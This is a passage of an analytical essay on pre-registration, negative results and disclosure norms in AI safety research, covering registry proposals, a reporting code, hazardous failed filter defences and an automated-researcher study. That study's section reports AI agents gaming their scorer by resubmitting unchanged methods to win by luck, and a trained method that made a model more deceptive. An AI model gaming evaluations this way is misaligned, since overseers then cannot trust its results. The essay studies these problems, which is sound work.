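Anthropic has proposed rules that would go further. According to The Decoder, developers of the most capable models would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. These rules would make it harder to hide an unfavourable finding about a product, but they don't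 appear to cover a safety method that a company tried, found useless and dropped before release.

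## Proposals for a registry and a reporting code in AI safety

A public registry could record the safety methods that teams try and then abandon. Aaron Scher outlined one in a forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, but concluded that it probably wasn't worth building.

### A registry with guaranteed publication

Scher proposed pairing a registry with a journal or similar venue that would guarantee publication in advance, as with registered reports. He hoped this would spare teams from repeating one another's failures. He also thought automated researchers might one day combine thousands of small studies, far more than a person could read, to forecast how an AI system would behave. Even negative results too minor to interest a human reader could help with these forecasts.

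A promise to publish everything would attract some bad experiments, so someone would have to check that teams had done the work competently. Scher suspected that the people qualified to do this might have better uses for their time. Reviewing only the protocol would save effort, but it wouldn't show whether the team had carried it out well.

The registry would also have gaps, because some safety research is private. It would need many researchers to take part, but Scher thought that even the AI safety community was giving in to publication bias. An incomplete registry could mislead people, because someone who found no record of an idea couldn't tell whether anyone had tried it. Scher was unsure whether a registry would make research more varied. It might lead researchers to cluster around the projects they saw there, or it might keep them from all trying the same bad idea first.

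Writing up a negative result may also take more time than it saves. Suppose a full paper takes four weeks to write, and there is a 10% chance that without it another team will spend 16 weeks on the same failed idea. The author would spend four weeks to save other people an average of 1.6 weeks. A two-page note that takes the author three days would be worthwhile even if it prevented only half of these repeats, since it would save other people about four working days on average.

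Scher's cheaper alternatives suit this problem well. He suggested small grants for writing up negative results, and public support from high-status researchers for publishing them. Grants would pay authors for work that mainly helps others. But authors would still choose which failures to write up, so readers wouldn't learn how many attempts the successes took.

Parts of the scheme already exist. General registries accept AI experiments, as Gringras's studies show, and several workshops take papers on failed methods. But they mostly don't promise to publish a study before its results are known. An existing workshop could make that promise without founding a journal, as the machine learning workshops of 2019 to 2021 did. Scher's doubts therefore seem stronger against a new institution than against adding the promise to an existing one.

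### A code for individual studies

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for how researchers conduct and report safety studies. The code is meant to let outsiders reconstruct and challenge a safety claim. Navaie doesn't claim that following it makes an AI system safe. The code has eight principles, and a rubric scores a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each. Four of the principles bear most directly on registration and negative results.

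| Principle | What researchers must do | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Register hypotheses, and release code, data and models before publication | Releasing enough material for scrutiny, or documenting what they withhold and why |
| Full reporting | Report all results, including null and negative ones, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest | Reporting failures alongside successes, with main outcomes fixed in advance or a clear reason for choosing them later, plus disclosures and a way to correct errors |
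| Proportionate claims | Match each claim to measured support, and register the analysis plan | Clear measures and baselines, enough detail, and at least one check of robustness |
| Independent verification | Commission a hostile replication of any major safety claim | A replication or structured attack by outsiders, or a release designed for one with a clear protocol |

The rubric is less strict than the principles. Two of the principles call for registration, but under the rubric a paper could earn full marks on the first three without a registered plan. A conference that wanted registration would have to ask for it separately.

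The requirements grow with the stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work mainly have to label their conjectures. Those making empirical claims that influence other research need a registered plan or an analysis plan, full reporting of null results and a replication package. Anyone who claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures needs an independent check, and anyone who uses a claim to justify deployment must follow the whole code. Søgaard and colleagues similarly wanted to require registration only where a false positive would do serious harm.

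Scaling the rules this way spares people who are only looking for ideas, but it makes the requirements depend on what authors claim. A team whose monitor fails makes no safety claim, and if it never writes a paper, nothing in the code would lead anyone to ask about the monitor.

Researchers could also satisfy a checklist while changing little, so Navaie adds seven safeguards:

1. Conferences and funders check the released materials of randomly chosen papers.
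2. A lottery decides which important safety claims an outside team must try to reproduce or refute.
3. Authors publish a digital fingerprint of each key file, which reveals later changes.
4. Authors keep a public page where anyone can report errors.
5. A public log records whatever authors withhold as hazardous or confidential.
6. Reports of adversarial testing state the threat, the limits on the attacker and the criteria for success.
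7. Authors disclose any access to models, computing power or tests that outsiders don't have.

The first two proposals would deter cheating only if conferences checked enough papers. If a conference audits 5% of papers, an author who fakes the materials for one paper has a 95% chance of not being caught, and an author who does it for ten papers still has about a 60% chance. None of the seven would directly reveal an experiment that never appeared in a paper. A fingerprint can prove that a file hasn't changed since its release, but not that the authors released every file.

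Like Scher, Navaie expects trouble with participation, because a laboratory that adopts the code alone pays for documentation and hostile replications while its rivals do not. He therefore wants conferences to require parts of the code for acceptance, regulators and buyers to ask for compliance, and funders to reserve 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. This funding could produce more published negative results than the reporting rules, because a team funded to refute a claim has a strong incentive to report that the claim failed.

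### What ten papers can show

Navaie registered a study of at least 30 safety papers to find out how common good practices already are. He planned to draw the papers at random from four research areas and have two people code each one for five markers. So far he has reported a pilot of ten papers, which he coded alone.

| Marker | Papers meeting it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial testing | 4 of 10 | 16.8% to 68.7% |
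| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0% to 27.8% |
| Remaining risks or limitations stated | 9 of 10 | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8% to 40.4% |

When none of *n* papers meets a marker, the upper end of this type of interval is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), which gives 27.8% for ten papers. It would fall to about 11% if the full study found none in 30. The pilot therefore suggests that independent verification is uncommon. But if one paper in five had it, a sample of ten would still contain none about one time in nine. The pilot gives much less information about complete reporting, which could be almost absent or present in two papers out of five.

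The intervals also assume a random sample, and Navaie doesn't explain how he chose the ten. Low scores support his case for the reporting code, and without a second coder nobody can tell how much his own judgement affected the scores.

No paper met the verification marker, which required citing an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside adversarial test of the paper's central claim. Another explanation for this zero is that other teams usually replicate a claim after it is published, when the original paper can no longer cite the replication. The result suggests that authors seldom obtain an outside check before publishing, but it doesn't measure how often others check the work later.

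Navaie is open about the smaller sample and the missing coder, and calls the pilot indicative. But his abstract describes the analysis as "grounded in a preregistered bibliometric baseline", which is too strong for a fragment of the registered study. He also plans to include the ten pilot papers in the full sample, so he will know much of his own coding before he starts on the rest. A second coder who hasn't seen his scores would help. The full study does not seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

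Navaie also tried the rubric on eight influential papers, chosen to cover different areas. A second person scored three of them and agreed on 83% of the scores. All eight papers received zero for full reporting. That seems harsh, since the rubric gives partial credit on selective reporting to a paper that merely notes some limitations, but the other parts of the full-reporting principle may have lowered the score. Full reporting did worse than independent verification, which averaged between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four areas in Navaie's table, although he stresses in his discussion that it scored near zero in every area.

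### When a failed defence is dangerous

Most of the negative results described so far could hardly help anyone cause harm. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that short arguments didn't help people answer questions about a story. Failed defences are more difficult to report safely because the details might help an attacker.

A team might register a test of a filter that several companies use to block dangerous requests, and find that the filter misses most requests phrased in a certain way. Publishing everything would show attackers the phrasing, but if the team publishes nothing, the companies will keep relying on the filter and other researchers may build on it.

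Withdrawing the registration may not keep a weakness secret either. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that the filter has a serious weakness, and that teams withdraw 80% of the tests that find one and 5% of the other tests. After a withdrawal, readers' estimate of the chance of a weakness would rise to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04), or 80%. If teams also withdrew 40% of the other tests, for lack of time or interest, it would rise only to 33%. Frequent withdrawals would therefore protect the secret better, but teams could hide ordinary failures just as easily, which the registry is meant to prevent.

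Scher raised this problem and a related one. If a registry left out dangerous topics, a novice could look for them by checking what was missing. He admitted that this argument is too broad, because it would also count against any clear survey of the field.

Navaie offers four levels of disclosure. Authors can release everything, publish with dangerous details removed, share sensitive material with vetted outsiders, or delay release but immediately announce that they are withholding something and why. He would use the same levels to protect trade secrets. He also proposes a procedure for hazardous findings.

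1. The lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert form a committee. A company's safety team may replace the expert if the knowledge is proprietary, but a claim that a method reduces serious risks still requires a named outsider.
2. The committee records who could misuse the material and how, how likely and harmful that would be, what might reduce the danger, which disclosure level applies, and when to reconsider.
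3. Its members sign a public log entry that gives the level, the review date and the categories of material withheld.
4. Anyone may challenge the decision. At least half of the committee that hears the challenge must be new.

Requiring named people to defend each restriction on sharing results would make it harder to hide an embarrassing failure by calling it hazardous. It would also be a heavy burden on a three-month project.

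Navaie believes that authors can reveal that a restriction exists, and the basic reason for it, without defeating its purpose. Whether they can depends on how hard the withheld details are to guess. If the filter fails only against a string of characters that took weeks of computing to find, an attacker learns little from the log. But if it fails whenever someone writes in an uncommon language, an attacker who learns that it has an undisclosed weakness may be able to find the problem in an afternoon.

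| Option | What the team does | When it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Publishes the phrasing after the companies fix the filter | Someone can fix the flaw | If people run their own copies of the filter, some may never install the fix |
| Partial disclosure | Publishes the failure rate but not the phrasing | The flaw is hard to rediscover | Readers can't fully check the experiment |
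| Restricted access | Gives the phrasing to the companies and a few vetted researchers | Others must check the result or act on it | Someone has to decide whom to trust, and each extra person could leak it |

The team could combine these options by telling the companies immediately, asking one outside group to repeat the test, publishing the failure rate, and releasing the phrasing after a fix. The replication would partly make up for the details that readers can't check.

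A team can avoid giving attackers signals by choosing its disclosure rule at registration, before it knows the result. If researchers published every test of such a filter after six months, whatever the result, attackers would learn nothing from the delay. Navaie doesn't specify when his committee must meet. If it met only after bad results, attackers could learn where to look from each new log entry.

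### When AI agents run the experiments

Scher imagined automated researchers reading negative results, and by August 2026 they were also producing them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems to reduce in small language models. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

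The score measured how far each method closed the gap between the original model's results and perfect results, combined over three to five benchmarks. A method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

For further testing, the researchers chose whichever leading method did best on a held-out benchmark, which the agents had never seen. The benchmark was then no longer a clean test of that method, so they tested the method on larger models and with Petri, an audit in which another AI system invents conversations meant to provoke the problem. They had not used the audit to select any methods. The chosen methods did better than the original model in almost every audit. For results on the held-out benchmark itself, the researchers reported whichever method had led the original ranking,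 and it beat the original model on all ten problems.

### The best of 100 useless methods

These precautions are necessary because the best of many attempts usually looks better than it is. Suppose 100 methods have no effect, and the measured improvement of each is luck, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that all 100 scores fall below *x* is Φ(*x*)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single score does. This chance is one half at *x* = 2.46, so the best score exceeds 2.46 half the time, and it averages about 2.5.

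On a 200-question benchmark where the model answers half the questions correctly, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The table shows how good the best of the useless methods will look on average, assuming the results are independent.

| Useless methods tried | Best result, in standard deviations | Apparent improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|
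| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 11.5 |

The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of attempts, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than one standard deviation. Readers still need to know the number, because a nine-point improvement that would be impressive from a single attempt is what luck alone would produce from 100.

Retesting the winner on new questions removes this advantage. But if the researchers retest the top three on 200 new questions and report the best score, luck raises it by about 0.85 standard deviations, or three points. Chen's team avoided this second bias by using the audit as the final test.

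In practice the results are correlated, which reduces the exaggeration, and the study's scoring rule reduces it further. With three independent benchmarks, a useless method has only a one-in-eight chance of improving on all of them. Even so, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best score, chosen from roughly 150, is biased upwards. They make this point when comparing the agents with 28 human researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

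Through monitoring, the researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by luck. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported method.

The winning method can also do poorly on other tests because it solves too narrow a problem. In one run, agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model is processing. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, which is probably too much to be luck. On two other benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means it made the model worse. Testing on new questions from the original benchmark would not have revealed this, because the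 method had learned to do well on that kind of question.

The ranking of methods was also less informative than it appeared. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the ranking, using a ten-point scale on which lower is safer. The top method scored 5.7, the one near the middle scored 5.4, and the original model scored 7.5. A method near the bottom scored 8.1. It had slightly improved the benchmark scores but made the model more deceptive in conversation. A report on only the top method would have left out this failure, which other researchers would want to know about.

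In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8. The best result was an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was optimising for the audit, so the audit was no longer an independent test of the best result.

### Keeping a record of every attempt

Agents multiply the number of attempts, but they also make attempts easier to record. In Chen's study, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before training. The system froze the text before any results came in, and a monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description. The evaluator scored only approved methods, so these agents, unlike human researchers, couldn't get an official score without a plan on file.

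The short papers contained no predicted effect or definition of failure, so they were not full pre-registrations. The fixed benchmarks and scoring rule made up for much of this by leaving agents little choice of analysis. The people in charge could still run the whole system several times and publish the best run.

Automated monitoring also eases Scher's worry about reviewers' time. However, Opus 4.8 was both researcher and monitor here, so it might overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

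Chen and colleagues published charts of the scores and a breakdown of the techniques that agents tried. They link to their code and benchmarks, but don't mention releasing the paper and score for each failed method. Those records already exist in a standard form, so releasing them should take far less work than writing up a failure by hand.

The study also includes a small test of whether sharing results helps. The agents normally posted their results, good and bad, to a shared forum. On sycophancy, their best method closed 23.3% of the gap when they had the forum and 17.1% when they didn't. This fits Scher's hope for better coordination, but each figure comes from one run, and Chen's team found that repeated runs differed by more than these two figures do. The agents also shared successes on the forum, so the comparison can't show how much sharing failures helped.

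Some evidence supports the opposite worry, that shared information makes everyone try the same thing. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one basic approach, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the existing literature. In another experiment, they gave each of five agents a different human idea to start from, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

An archive of these failures would need careful reading. A method that fails after half an hour of training on a small model might work with more training or a larger model. Fifty failed variations on one idea might also amount to only one or two independent tests.

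Information hazards would be harder to manage at this scale because a committee of three could not examine 1,601 records one by one. Researchers would have to set release rules for each category of result before the agents started. For example, they might release every failed method for reducing sycophancy but restrict access to failed defences against jailbreaks.
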